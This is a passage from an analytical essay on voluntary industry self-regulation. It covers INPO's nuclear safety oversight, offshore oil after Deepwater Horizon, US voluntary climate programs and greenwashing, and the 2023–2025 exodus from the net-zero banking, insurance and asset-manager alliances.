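The June 2000 ranking could help separate these explanations because it gave members new information about one another. Companies that reciprocate would have done more if their rivals were doing better than expected, and less if their rivals were doing worse. Companies that only feared embarrassment would have improved if they ranked near the bottom, whatever they had expected of the others. A researcher would need to know what members believed before the ranking, and would have only about two years of data before the association announced certification.

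## Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

US nuclear utilities have long had the controls that Responsible Care lacked in its early years: outside inspections, a rating for every plant and real consequences for a bad rating. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The commission President Carter appointed to investigate the accident concluded that obeying government rules was not enough to guarantee safety and that the industry had to set and enforce its own standards, as INPO's former president recounts (Pate, in *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis*).

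### Why one accident threatened every owner

The public's reaction to Three Mile Island kept the US nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades, according to *Changing Business as Usual*, part of the presidential Oil Spill Commission's report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. Accidents abroad can do similar damage. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, writes that the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan halted an expected revival of nuclear construction in the United States and spurred Germany to close its plants. The title of Rees's history of the industry's transformation, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this risk that one operator's accident will hurt the others.

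Owners are still tempted to free ride when an accident at one plant would hurt them all. Suppose there are 25 owners, and an accident at any plant would cost its owner $600 million and each of the others $100 million. A $10 million safety program lowers the chance of an accident at one plant by one percentage point. This saves the plant's owner $6 million on average, so the owner would lose $4 million by paying for the program, while the other 24 owners together would gain $24 million.

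They therefore have good reason to monitor the plant and press its owner to act. A penalty of slightly more than $4 million, such as a higher insurance premium, would make the program worth buying.

### How the controls work

INPO and its members agree on standards, which often go beyond what the law requires. A team then visits each plant about every two years. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes teams of 15 to 20 people, including staff from other utilities, who watch work at the plant and test its operators in a simulator. In 2006 utilities lent INPO more than 600 employees for short assignments of this kind.

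The team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting. After a 1983 workshop, INPO began giving chief executives an overall assessment of their plants, which became a rating from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced safety margin). INPO delivers the rating privately, and members may not share reports with outsiders. But members can compare their plants with the whole industry on many measures of performance, as an INPO executive explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). Utilities can thus see much of one another's results, which early members of Responsible Care could not easily do.

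Ratings also affect what utilities pay for insurance. Members of the industry's collective insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, have authorized it to read INPO's reports on their plants. A utility with a poor rating may pay more. The owners of other plants also have money at stake in the insurer.

If a utility does not respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. The last step is to suspend the utility's membership, which would make insurance harder to get. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to do this. In its first 15 years, it persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed specific safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

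INPO has the backing of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can order a plant to close. INPO tells utilities about any violations they must report to the NRC, and has to make sure the agency finds out if they don't. In the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, INPO describes the two bodies' roles as complementary. The NRC inspects for compliance with federal rules, while INPO judges performance more broadly. The NRC's chair told Camacho that INPO's reviews are far more intrusive than the agency's own.

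### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows what these controls could and could not do in the 1980s. In January 1988 Pate sent a 12-page history of INPO's dealings with Philadelphia Electric, the plant's operator, to a committee of the company's board. Austin, a senior executive at the company, forwarded it to the NRC (Austin 1988).

INPO found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the company's two top executives. It returned earlier than usual in December 1985, rated the plant 5 and wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". Pate met the top executives privately in April 1986. INPO evaluated the plant early again that October and improved its rating to 4.

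Less than five months later, on March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. The company's investigation later produced allegations that nearly all the control room operators had slept or been inattentive at some point. Witnesses also described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

INPO had identified weak management more than two years before the shutdown, but the reports of sleeping came from six General Electric engineers. The company had hired them to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. They told managers what they saw, and when nothing improved, they went to the NRC. People who work every shift can see conduct that a team visiting every year or two may miss, especially if the staff know it is coming.

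INPO put more pressure on the company after the shutdown. At the chief executive's request, it formed a panel of five industry advisers, who criticized management for blaming the plant's staff instead of accepting responsibility. In September 1987 INPO rated the plant 5 again. When its team presented further findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why it was telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganized.

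In December the company refused to let INPO see the records of its internal investigation, but relented when Pate insisted. In a letter to the board the following month, he held senior management responsible and called for major changes at headquarters. He also asked the company to give copies of it to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

When Austin forwarded the letter, he wrote that management accepted full responsibility. By then the company had hired 29 outsiders for its nuclear organization and was looking for another to lead it. Pate's letter may have helped, but the plant was already closed and the company needed the NRC's approval to restart it. Before the shutdown, more than two years of criticism from INPO, joined by the NRC, had not been enough to bring about these changes.

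### The record since 1980

The industry's performance improved greatly after INPO's founding. One common measure is automatic scrams, in which a plant's safety systems shut down the reactor without warning. By INPO's figures, the typical US reactor had 7.3 scrams per 7,000 hours of operation in 1980, 4.2 in 1985 and 1.2 in 1990. By 2006 the median was zero. The share of safety systems that met the industry's target for 2010 rose from 79% in 1990 to 97% in 2006. Workers' collective exposure to radiation fell to about a seventh of its 1980s level.

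It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every US nuclear utility has belonged to it since the beginning, so, unlike in the chemical industry, there are no non-members to compare with members. The NRC was also pressing utilities during those years, often about the same problems. At Peach Bottom, the agency's most senior officials met the chief executive to express concern a few months after Pate did. Plants also aged, which could have reduced scrams as crews gained experience and fixed early faults, or increased them as equipment wore out.

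Rees, who drew on well over a hundred interviews, portrays INPO as a powerful force for change. Camacho describes a 1998 MIT modeling study that found INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns. Both studies deserve some weight, but neither can show what would have happened without INPO. INPO wrote in 2007 that it took pride in its contribution but did not take credit for the industry's success.

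The indicators are also limited measures of safety. In 2002 the reactor vessel lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio turned out to be badly degraded, and INPO concluded that a poor safety culture had contributed. At the time, the industry's scrams were already close to their lowest level. INPO wrote in 2007 that it had not given any plant its lowest rating, 5, for more than a decade, so Davis-Besse cannot have had that rating in the years before the discovery.

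Progress has also become harder to sustain. Scrams increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years at record lows, and INPO says its members are struggling to meet a goal of halving serious equipment and operating problems from their 2021 level.

### What deregulation changed

Starting in the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors before and after their sale with reactors that were not sold and found that safety improved, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it. An owner that sells power at market prices loses revenue whenever a reactor stops, so it has a strong reason to avoid incidents.

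Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in this research's data and methods. They found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns, and no significant effect when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in *Comment* (2019). Deregulation therefore may not have made reactors safer, but neither analysis suggests that it made them more dangerous. Deregulation also cannot explain the early progress, since more than four fifths of the fall in scrams between 1980 and 2006 had happened by 1990.

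These studies help show whether INPO's system depended on its members not competing. Before deregulation, most utilities sold power in their own territories at prices set by state officials, so a utility could admit a mistake to its peers without the risk of losing customers to them. Afterwards, some members competed in the same wholesale markets, where one company's shutdown could raise the price that others received. The studies do not measure INPO's effect, because it continued to supervise both the sold and the unsold reactors.

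INPO reports that members nevertheless kept sharing safety and equipment information but withheld their costs and marketing plans. Competition evidently did not end the arrangement, but the system was already about 20 years old by then, and buyers of wholesale power have little reason to choose a supplier by its reactors' safety record. Companies that compete on their reputation for safety, or that would have to reveal valuable designs to an inspector, might find INPO's methods much harder to accept.

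### Offshore oil after Deepwater Horizon

The explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010 killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The Oil Spill Commission recommended that the oil industry police itself to supplement government oversight, and pointed to INPO as an example (Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*). At the time, INPO inspected 104 reactors belonging to 26 utilities.

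Oil companies were in a different position. The commission's list of 79 losses of well control in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009 includes more than 40 companies. Each well also involves several firms. BP was in charge of the Deepwater Horizon's well, Transocean ran the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement. The commission blamed all three for mistakes. An inspector would find it harder to give one chief executive a rating for such an operation.

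Oil companies compete directly for drilling rights and have less reason than nuclear operators to pay for a rival's safety. After the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill in 1989, Exxon spent about $2.1 billion on the cleanup. Other companies faced stricter laws, but the public kept buying oil.

The American Petroleum Institute and other industry groups created the Center for Offshore Safety after the disaster. The institute is also the industry's main lobbyist, and the commission had already found that this role weakened the institute's safety standards. Industry officials told the commission that the standards were increasingly set at a level almost every company could easily meet. In 2016 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, called for an independent offshore safety organization that did no lobbying, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Report calls for independent offshore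 oil and gas safety organization* (2016). INPO, by contrast, avoids promoting nuclear power to the public or legislators because doing so could damage its credibility.

### Reciprocity or enforcement

Pate's letter describes the industry sending advisers to Philadelphia Electric and demanding changes when the company did too little about safety. This looks like enforcement by peers, backed by the insurer and the NRC. Students in the public goods game, by contrast, contribute less when they see others contributing too little. A utility that responded that way, by cutting its own safety spending, would have made an accident at its own plant more likely without putting much pressure on Philadelphia Electric.

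Reciprocity may still help sustain the enforcement. Each station sends INPO 30 to 40 reports a year about problems it has had, and utilities lend out staff they could use at their own plants. A utility might be less willing to do either if others stopped. Nobody has been able to test this, because no utility has left, and one that did could have trouble getting insurance.

Several features of the system make such close inspection easier for utilities to accept. Utilities help write the standards, and many of the inspectors come from plants that will soon be inspected themselves. Confidentiality rules forbid members from using what they learn for commercial advantage. INPO also gives practical help, and made 289 assistance visits in 2006.

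Much of this help pays for itself. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple scram costs a plant about $10 million. INPO's entire budget in 2007 was $81.6 million, or about $3 million per member. A utility could gain from membership even if it didn't care how its peers behaved, just as chemical companies could gain from preventing accidents.

New reactor companies have been slower to see these benefits. Of nine companies in a federal program to test advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's program for suppliers by April 2026, though another hoped to join that year. An accident at one of their reactors could harm the whole industry, but this shared risk alone has not persuaded most of them to join. Most have never built a reactor, and some are years from producing power. They may find INPO harder to avoid once they need insurance, because insurers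 consult its standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

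## Early and late joiners in US climate programs

Climate Challenge, which ran from 1994 to 2000, asked US electric utilities to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. It had almost none of the nuclear industry's controls. Every nuclear utility belonged to INPO from the beginning, but utilities joined Climate Challenge at different times or not at all, so researchers can compare early members with later ones.

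### Why joining cost little

In 1993, after failing to get an energy tax through Congress, President Clinton promised to return US emissions to their 1990 level by 2000. His administration was also considering tradable emission permits, which worried the utilities because they were among the country's largest emitters. Their trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, helped create the voluntary program Climate Challenge with the Department of Energy to show that regulation was unnecessary. The department wrote on the program's website that "an effective voluntary effort may negate the need for legislation or regulation". It also suggested that early cuts might earn credit under a future law.

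Utilities could choose one or more of six kinds of pledge, listed in *Can Voluntary Environmental Program Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* (Heo, Krutilla and Good, 2009). Four of them set a level for emissions, either in total or per unit of electricity. The other two were to pay for a particular project or contribute to an industry initiative, and a utility that chose only these could increase its total emissions without breaking its pledge. Each utility set its own target and reported its own progress. The department reviewed the reports but did not penalize members that fell short, and members could leave at any time.

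Staying out could draw public criticism. Nine months after the main signing ceremony, the Council on Economic Priorities, a nonprofit, put Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly because the company had not joined Climate Challenge.

### Who joined early

Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 investor-owned utilities, which produced 61% of US electricity between 1995 and 2000. They classified the 62 utilities that signed at the official ceremony in March 1995 as early joiners. These utilities had spent more than a year negotiating the program's rules with the department. The 21 late joiners signed between the end of 1995 and the end of 1998, and the other 49 utilities never joined.

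The researchers first estimated how a utility's traits and surroundings affected its chances of joining early, joining late or staying out.

| Trait | Early joiners, compared with non-members | Late joiners, compared with non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental voting record of the state's members of Congress | Stronger | No clear difference |
| Spending on cases before regulators | Somewhat higher | No clear difference |
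| Membership in the Edison Electric Institute | More common | No clear difference |
| Place among the four largest sellers in a state | More common | No clear difference |
| Investment in air pollution controls | Higher | Lower |
| Share of electricity from fossil fuels | No clear difference | Lower |
| Number of subsidiaries | Higher | Higher |

The odds of joining early rather than staying out were about 2.4 times as high for utilities that belonged to the trade association. They were about 2.8 times as high for utilities that were among the largest sellers in a state, which Delmas and Montes-Sancho used as a measure of visibility. The odds were about 35% higher where the state's members of Congress scored 20 points higher on a 100-point scale of environmental voting.

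Utilities with the most to fear from regulation thus tended to join first, as the theory of preemption predicts. The effect of the trade association is harder to interpret because, as with the metal finishers, members may have followed one another's example or joined because their association asked them to.

### Whether early joiners cut their emissions

Delmas and Montes-Sancho corrected for self-selection the same way as in the study of metal finishers. They estimated each utility's probability of joining and used it to explain the utility's carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt-hour from 1996 to 2000.

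Members as a whole did no better than non-members. But early joiners emitted 0.49 tons less per megawatt-hour than non-members, a statistically significant difference. Late joiners emitted 0.19 tons more than non-members, which was not significant. Delmas and Montes-Sancho conclude that early joiners cooperated in substance and that late joiners' participation was symbolic.

The estimate for early joiners is too large to take literally. By this estimate, joining early would have cut the average US utility's emissions by 70%, from 0.69 tons per megawatt-hour in 1996 to about 0.20 tons by 2000. Even a modern gas-fired plant emits roughly 0.4 tons. Delmas and Montes-Sancho report a reduction of 14.1%, which appears to be the 70% divided by five years.

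One likely reason for the implausible figure is that the analysis models each utility's yearly emissions without adjusting for its emissions before the program. If early joiners were already cleaner in ways that the other variables did not capture, the difference would look like an effect of joining. The correction for self-selection has the same weakness as the one in the study of metal finishers, because political pressure may have reduced emissions directly.

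The evidence about late joiners is weak because there are only 21 of them, and the margin of error is wide enough to include a cut of about a third from the 1996 average. Late joiners also had less time to make cuts. Ten of the 18 late agreements date from 1997 or 1998, and a utility cannot replace a power plant in two or three years.

An earlier study, *Voluntary behavior by electric utilities* (Welch, Mazur and Bretschneider, 2000), examined large utilities east of the Rocky Mountains between 1995 and 1997. It found that members cut their emissions no more than non-members did, and that those expected to make larger pledges cut less. The sample was small, with 41 utilities by Heo and colleagues' count, and covered only the program's first years.

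This result is hard to attribute to late joiners. Utilities had signed 106 of the program's 124 agreements by the March 1995 ceremony, so most members in those years were early joiners. If early joiners made large cuts, most of those cuts must have come after 1997 or from utilities outside the sample.

Heo and colleagues followed 358 power plants from 1990 to 2006, using fixed effects to compare each plant with its own earlier record. They separated two ways of reducing emissions:

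*CO₂ per unit of electricity = (CO₂ per unit of heat) × (heat per unit of electricity)*

A plant lowers its emissions per unit of heat by switching to a cleaner fuel, and it lowers the heat needed per unit of electricity by wasting less. During the program, members' plants switched to cleaner fuels, but their emissions per unit of electricity did not fall significantly more than those of other plants. This could happen if the plants became less efficient. For example, a plant that emits 5% less per unit of heat but needs 5% more heat per unit of electricity emits almost as much per unit of electricity as before.

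After 2000, members' emissions per unit of electricity did fall relative to other plants', perhaps because earlier investments took time to have an effect. Their total emissions rose during the program and afterwards. Heo and colleagues did not separate early from late joiners, but since most members had joined early, the results make a 70% cut by early joiners even harder to believe. Early joiners still plausibly did more than late ones, but by a much smaller margin.

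### Reporting the good news

Companies could also publicize their efforts through a national greenhouse gas registry, known as 1605(b) after the section of the 1992 Energy Policy Act that created it. The registry let companies choose much of what they reported. A company could report its total emissions or only selected projects. It could measure reductions against a past year or against an estimate of what would have happened without the project. It could count a fall in emissions per unit of output as a reduction, even if its total emissions had risen.

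Suppose a utility saves 100,000 tons of carbon dioxide by improving one plant and emits 300,000 tons more by running another plant harder. It can report the 100,000-ton reduction and leave out the increase, though its total emissions have risen by 200,000 tons. *Greenwash*, an economic analysis of such behavior, defines the term as disclosing good news about a company's environmental or social record while withholding the bad.

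Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared the reductions that electric utilities reported with their actual emissions. Participants as a group reported reductions, but their emissions rose while non-participants' emissions fell. Participants may have been growing faster, so the rise does not show that the registry made them dirtier. Kim and Lyon found that participation had no significant effect on changes in carbon intensity.

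Participants tended to be large and face strong regulatory pressure. Pressure from environmental groups made utilities less likely to take part, and Kim and Lyon suggest that the groups saw the registry as greenwash. A company that joins to improve its reputation gains little if the people it wants to impress distrust the program.

Selective reporting also makes reciprocity harder. A utility that wanted to match its rivals' efforts could see what they reported, but it would have had to look up their emissions elsewhere to learn whether they had cut them.

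### Climate Wise and manufacturers' energy bills

EPA's Climate Wise program, which ran from 1993 to 2000, asked industrial companies to estimate their emissions, pledge specific actions and report their progress. In return, they received publicity and free advice from energy experts. At its peak, the program had more than 600 members. Members tended to be large, have more money and spend more on research, according to Brouhle, Graham and Harrington (2013).

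In *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US*, Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2007) used confidential census records to track members' spending on fuel and electricity. They traced 377 Climate Wise participants to 2,311 plants, and did the same for manufacturers that reported to the 1605(b) registry. They estimated how likely each plant was to join in a given year from its size, growth, energy use, industry and region. They then paired each new member with a non-member that had been about equally likely to join, and compared how their spending changed.

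Neither Climate Wise nor the registry changed spending by more than about 10%, and the effects were probably below 5%. There was almost no evidence that either program reduced fuel spending. Climate Wise members' electricity costs may have risen by 3–5% at first, but the difference disappeared after two years. Registry participants' electricity costs fell by 4–8%, and the reduction lasted at least three years. Many registry participants also belonged to other government programs, which may explain part of the reduction.

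Energy spending is an imperfect measure of emissions. A plant that replaces coal with gas may emit less without saving money, and some chemical companies in Climate Wise pledged to cut nitrous oxide, which does not appear in an energy bill. Still, most companies that made large cuts in energy use should have spent less on energy.

The study also provides a rough check on whether early joiners do more. In a simpler comparison without matched pairs, manufacturers that first reported to the registry in 1994 cut their electricity costs by 9%, while later groups showed no clear change. But in Climate Wise, the 1994 members' electricity costs rose by 6%. Manufacturers therefore don't consistently show the same pattern as utilities.

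Morgenstern and colleagues were not surprised by the small effects, because companies already have a financial reason to save energy and a program must persuade them to do more than they would for that reason alone. An article in the magazine *Resources* (2007) compared several energy and climate programs and found the weakest effects in Climate Wise and the German industry pledge, where companies had the weakest incentives. Overall, though, differences in incentives seemed to matter only a little.

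### Share prices and Climate Leaders

EPA started Climate Leaders in 2002. Members had to measure their greenhouse gas emissions and then set a goal for reducing them over five to ten years, which they usually announced within a year of joining. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn (2011), in *Voluntary Corporate Environmental Initiatives and Shareholder Wealth*, examined how investors responded. They calculated each company's abnormal return:

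*abnormal return = R − (a + b × M)*

Here *R* is the return on the company's shares that day and *M* is the return on the whole market. The numbers *a* and *b* describe how the shares had moved with the market over roughly the previous year. The researchers added up the abnormal returns from the day before the announcement to the day after, and left out companies that had other important news at the time.

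A company's shares fell about 1.0% when it joined and another 1.1% when it announced a goal for cutting emissions. Share prices did not change significantly for companies that endorsed the Ceres Principles, a more general environmental code. Investors apparently expected a specific promise to cut emissions to cost a company more than it brought in, as contributing does for a player in a public goods game.

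The fall in companies' market value when they joined may overstate the cost of the cuts. Excluding announcements during the financial crisis of late 2008, the average company that joined lost about $3 billion in market value. For a company that emits 5 million tons a year, a 16% cut, the average goal in the study, would cost $40 million a year at $50 a ton. That cost would have a present value of about $400 million if it continued forever and investors discounted it at 10%. Investors may also have taken membership as a sign that managers cared less about profits. Consistent with this, shares fell further at companies where shareholders had weaker rights.

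Companies were more likely to join if they had faced more shareholder resolutions on climate change or already had environmental strengths, such as pollution prevention programs. Some managers may therefore have joined under pressure and others because they cared about the environment.

Share prices fell more for companies that joined in 2006–08 than for those that joined in 2002–05. If the later members had joined only for show and investors had known it, their share prices should have fallen less than those of the early members. But investors may have misjudged what the later members would do, and the study did not measure emissions.

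Rivals' share prices did not change significantly when a company joined a program, but they fell when it announced a goal. Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn think investors may have expected stricter regulation of the whole industry. Investors may also have expected rivals to match the goal, as competitors did after narrow shareholder votes.

### How growth can hide falling effort

Coglianese and Nash point out that a voluntary program's total effect depends on the number of participants and the average effect on each. Governments can easily count participants, but the average effect is much harder to measure. In October 1996, the Department of Energy announced that Climate Challenge members had promised to reduce, avoid or absorb more than 44 million metric tons of carbon equivalent by 2000. These promises equaled nearly half of the cuts the United States had pledged internationally, but they did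 not measure the program's actual effect.

Suppose 60 utilities of equal size join at the start and each cuts its emissions by 10%. Another 20 join later and cut nothing. Membership has grown by a third and the total reduction is the same, but the average cut has fallen to 7.5%. If the early members notice this and reduce their own cuts to 6%, the average falls to 4.5% and the total reduction shrinks by 40%.

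A program's average can fall simply because new members do less, without anyone responding to anyone else. It can also fall because early members reciprocate, much like students who give less after seeing others give little. Researchers cannot tell from the average alone how much of a decline comes from each. They need to follow the same early members over time.

Average effort can even appear to rise in reported figures. Between 1994 and 2004, the number of organizations reporting to the 1605(b) registry roughly doubled, while the direct reductions they reported more than quadrupled, from 63 million to 277 million metric tons, so the average reported reduction about doubled. Kim and Lyon's findings show why this average is a poor measure of actual emissions.

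### Reciprocity or a borrowed reputation

Late joiners could be conditional cooperators that waited for proof that others would contribute, or companies that wanted to share the early joiners' good reputation. Both would join after a group of respected companies had done so, but conditional cooperators should then have made about as much effort as they believed the others were making.

The evidence from Climate Challenge favors the view that late joiners sought to benefit from other members' reputations. They had invested less in pollution controls than even the utilities that stayed out, and there is no sign that they cut emissions more than non-members after joining. They faced no more political pressure than non-members, so an urgent need to head off regulation does not explain their decision well. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that they wanted to be associated with greener companies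 and avoid being singled out, as Virginia Power had been. By the time many of them joined, the Department of Energy had already announced large pledges, so they may also have thought that the program could succeed without them.

However, late joiners also got less of their electricity from fossil fuels, so they may have had less to cut. Some may have matched only what they could see other members do, which was sign up and list projects. As with Responsible Care, late joiners may also have been reciprocating but expected other members to do little. Welch and colleagues' results suggest that this expectation could have been correct.

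Early joiners' reactions would be more informative. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that early joiners tolerated symbolic members because leaving would have attracted attention and might have destroyed the agreement. But they could have stayed and quietly done less, and the study cannot show whether they did because it combines data from 1996 to 2000.

Yearly data on the 62 early joiners could show whether their progress slowed after others joined and did little. A slowdown alone would not prove reciprocity, because deregulation began in the same years and gave utilities a reason to burn more cheap coal. The evidence would be stronger if progress slowed most among early joiners with late joiners as neighbors, provided that competition arrived at the same time in the places compared.

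## The collapse of the net-zero finance alliances

Between 2023 and 2025, many of the world's largest insurers and banks left climate alliances they had joined a few years earlier. Two of the alliances closed, and a third, for asset managers, suspended its work for a year.

When firms join a voluntary program, it is hard to tell whether they are following their rivals or responding to pressure that all of them face. Exits from the net-zero alliances offer a better test because the pressure to leave was uneven. It came mainly from Republican politicians in the United States, who said that membership might break antitrust law, but firms everywhere could see who had left. If firms with little to fear from US politicians also left, their rivals' exits may have been the reason.

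Firms could leave easily, however, so leaving is weak evidence of reciprocity on its own. A reciprocating firm would also do less of the work that membership involved.

### What members promised

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 under the finance arm of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP FI). UNEP FI's *Commitment Statement* (2021) committed the banks that signed it to bring the emissions from their lending and investment to net zero by 2050, in line with limiting warming to 1.5°C. Most of these emissions come from a bank's clients, so to reduce them a bank must lend to different companies or persuade its borrowers to emit less.

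Banks had 18 months from joining to set their first targets for 2030 and 36 months to set targets for most of nine high-emitting sectors, according to UNEP FI's guide for members. They also had to publish a plan and report their progress every year.

The target-setting rules applied on a "comply or explain" basis, so a bank could depart from them if it explained why. The pledge had no penalty for missing a target, and the guide called only for good-faith efforts on matters within a bank's control. Signatories wrote that they expected governments to keep their climate promises, but did not make their own efforts depend on what other banks did.

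The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, launched in July 2021, asked less of its members. They had until July 31, 2023, to publish at least one of five types of target, as Slaughter and May's *Net-Zero Insurance Alliance (NZIA) launches Target-Setting Protocol* explains. These included targets for working with clients as well as for cutting emissions. UNEP stressed in its *Public statement by the United Nations Environment Programme* that members could leave at any time and for any reason.

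The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative started in December 2020 with 30 firms. Its members promised to support the goal of net-zero emissions by 2050, partly by working with clients on the clients' emissions goals, according to ESG Today's *Net Zero Investor Coalition Hits Pause After BlackRock Exit*.

### The insurers leave

The insurers' alliance had about 30 members at its peak. Munich Re left first, on March 31, 2023, citing "material antitrust risks" because members held so much of the insurance market. Zurich and Hannover Re followed. On May 15, the attorneys general of 23 Republican-run states wrote to the members, asking about their membership and threatening legal action. By June 2, 12 of the 28 members had left, including Allianz and AXA, which had chaired the alliance, according to Insurance Journal's *Breakup of Insurers’ Climate Coalition Driven by U.S. Regulation Fears* (2023).

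In early July 2023, with 12 members left, the alliance stopped requiring members to set or publish targets (Wilkes, 2023, *UN Climate Alliance Scraps Emissions Rules for Insurers After Exodus*). It had 11 members when UNEP replaced it with a discussion forum in April 2024 (Insurance Insider, *FIT for purpose*).

The timing suggests that the letter caused most of the exits. State officials had also threatened banks and asset managers, but few of those firms left in 2023, even though they could see the insurers leaving. Two insurance industry sources and a former regulator told Reuters that insurers responded differently because states have more legal authority over them. States are the main regulators of insurers in the United States, while large banks and asset managers answer mostly to federal agencies.

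Munich Re and Allianz stayed in a separate alliance for asset owners. Munich Re considered the antitrust risk there "significantly lower" because members held a smaller share of the market. If these companies had simply lost faith in joint climate action, they would probably have left both alliances.

Legal risk explains some exits better than others. Most of the insurers that left had large US businesses, but some had very little business there. People familiar with the remaining members' discussions said those members were unnerved by the exits of insurers with little US business, and of insurers whose lawyers had assured them they were not breaking the law. Britain's Aviva said in June that it planned to stay, but Insurance Insider later listed it among the companies that had left.

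### The banks and asset managers follow

The banking alliance kept growing after the insurers' alliance collapsed. In March 2024 its members voted to extend their targets to the bonds and shares they help clients issue (UNEP FI, 2024). By October it had grown from 43 banks at its launch to 144, with $74 trillion in assets, 41% of the world total, according to IEEFA's *Quitting climate alliances risks trust and transparency*.

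Goldman Sachs left on December 6, 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Wells Fargo, Bank of America and Citigroup left before the end of the year, and Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase followed in early January (ESG Dive). Four large Canadian banks left together on January 17, three days before Trump's inauguration (Free Malaysia Today, *Top Canadian banks quit climate coalition ahead of Trump inauguration*, 2025). By the end of January, Canada's other two big banks, Scotiabank and Royal Bank of Canada, had also left.

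Sumitomo Mitsui was the first Japanese bank to leave, on March 4. Nomura followed a week later, when the alliance had roughly 130 members, according to The Japan Times (2025). Mitsubishi UFJ and Norinchukin had also left by March 25, so the alliance had lost four of its six Japanese members in three weeks. HSBC left in July, and Barclays and UBS left in August.

By mid-August the alliance had 125 members with $41 trillion in assets, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Since October, its membership had fallen by only 13%, but its members' combined assets had fallen by about 45%. On August 27 it suspended its activities while members voted on whether to replace it with published guidance. They approved the change, and the alliance closed in early October, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

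The asset managers' group had more than 325 members when BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left on January 9, 2025, citing legal inquiries from officials and confusion over its climate efforts. The group suspended its work four days later (Insurance Journal's *Investor Climate Group Suspends Activities After BlackRock Exit* (2025)).

The investment group restarted in February 2026 with more than 250 members and a pledge that no longer mentions 2050. Cyprus Mail's *Net zero investment group drops 2050 target after US political backlash* (2026) reports that the group dropped its explicit requirement for shorter-term targets, while IPE reports that members must still set them.

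### Comparing countries

The banks' exits broadly followed the amount of pressure they faced.

| Banks | Source of pressure | Exits by August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Six large US banks | State investigations into all six | All left, December to January |
| Canada's six largest banks | Mainly through their US business | All left in January |
| Six Japanese members | Mainly through their US business | Four left in March |
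| Large British and Swiss banks | Mainly through their US business | HSBC, Barclays and UBS left in July and August |
| Large European Union banks | Through US business, but the EU has made net zero law | None left, though some were wavering |

US banks had a direct reason to leave. After they did, the Texas attorney general ended investigations into four of them, ESG Dive reports. Leaving brought a form of regulatory relief, which firms in the 33/50 program appeared to get by joining.

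Small members stayed longer. Three smaller US banks, Amalgamated Bank, Areti Bank and Climate First Bank, were still members when the large US banks were leaving (BusinessWorld, *Exodus by big Wall Street banks from top climate group worries advocates*). Two Canadian credit unions, Vancity and Coast Capital, were still listed the day after the four large Canadian banks left (Bickis 2025, *Four of Canada's biggest banks leave climate alliance*). Small lenders are less attractive political targets, but they may also pay less attention to what large banks such as Goldman Sachs do.

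In the European Union, ING, ABN Amro, Swedbank, SEB and Danske Bank still publicly supported the alliance in August 2025. An unnamed person cited in Insurance Journal said the EU banks that might leave were large ones with sizeable US businesses. Since all EU banks could see what other banks were doing, this also suggests that pressure mattered more than other banks' example.

The asset managers' group provides a clearer comparison. Only 12 of the 44 US members it had when it suspended its work re-signed, a loss of 73%. Membership outside the United States fell by roughly 15%, from about 281 to about 238. US managers may have been following their closest rivals, but two US firms, State Street and Wellington, re-signed only for their European businesses. The same executives, with the same knowledge of their rivals, made different choices for different regions. Legal risk is one likely reason.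 Another is client demand, since more than 50 asset owners had publicly urged managers to take part (Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, 2026).

Some researchers argue in Currency's *Banks retreat from climate change commitments* (2025) that the alliances never made much business sense and that fossil fuels remained profitable. This could explain why political pressure worked so quickly, but it does not explain why US banks left before European ones, which could also profit from fossil fuels.

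### How one exit can lead to another

When some banks face more pressure to leave than others, their exits can lead the others to leave too. Barclays said that after so many departures the alliance "no longer has the membership to support our transition". EU bank executives had said that one reason they stayed was access to other banks, and each exit made that access less useful. JPMorgan's asset management arm likewise said it left the asset managers' group because the group had suspended its work.

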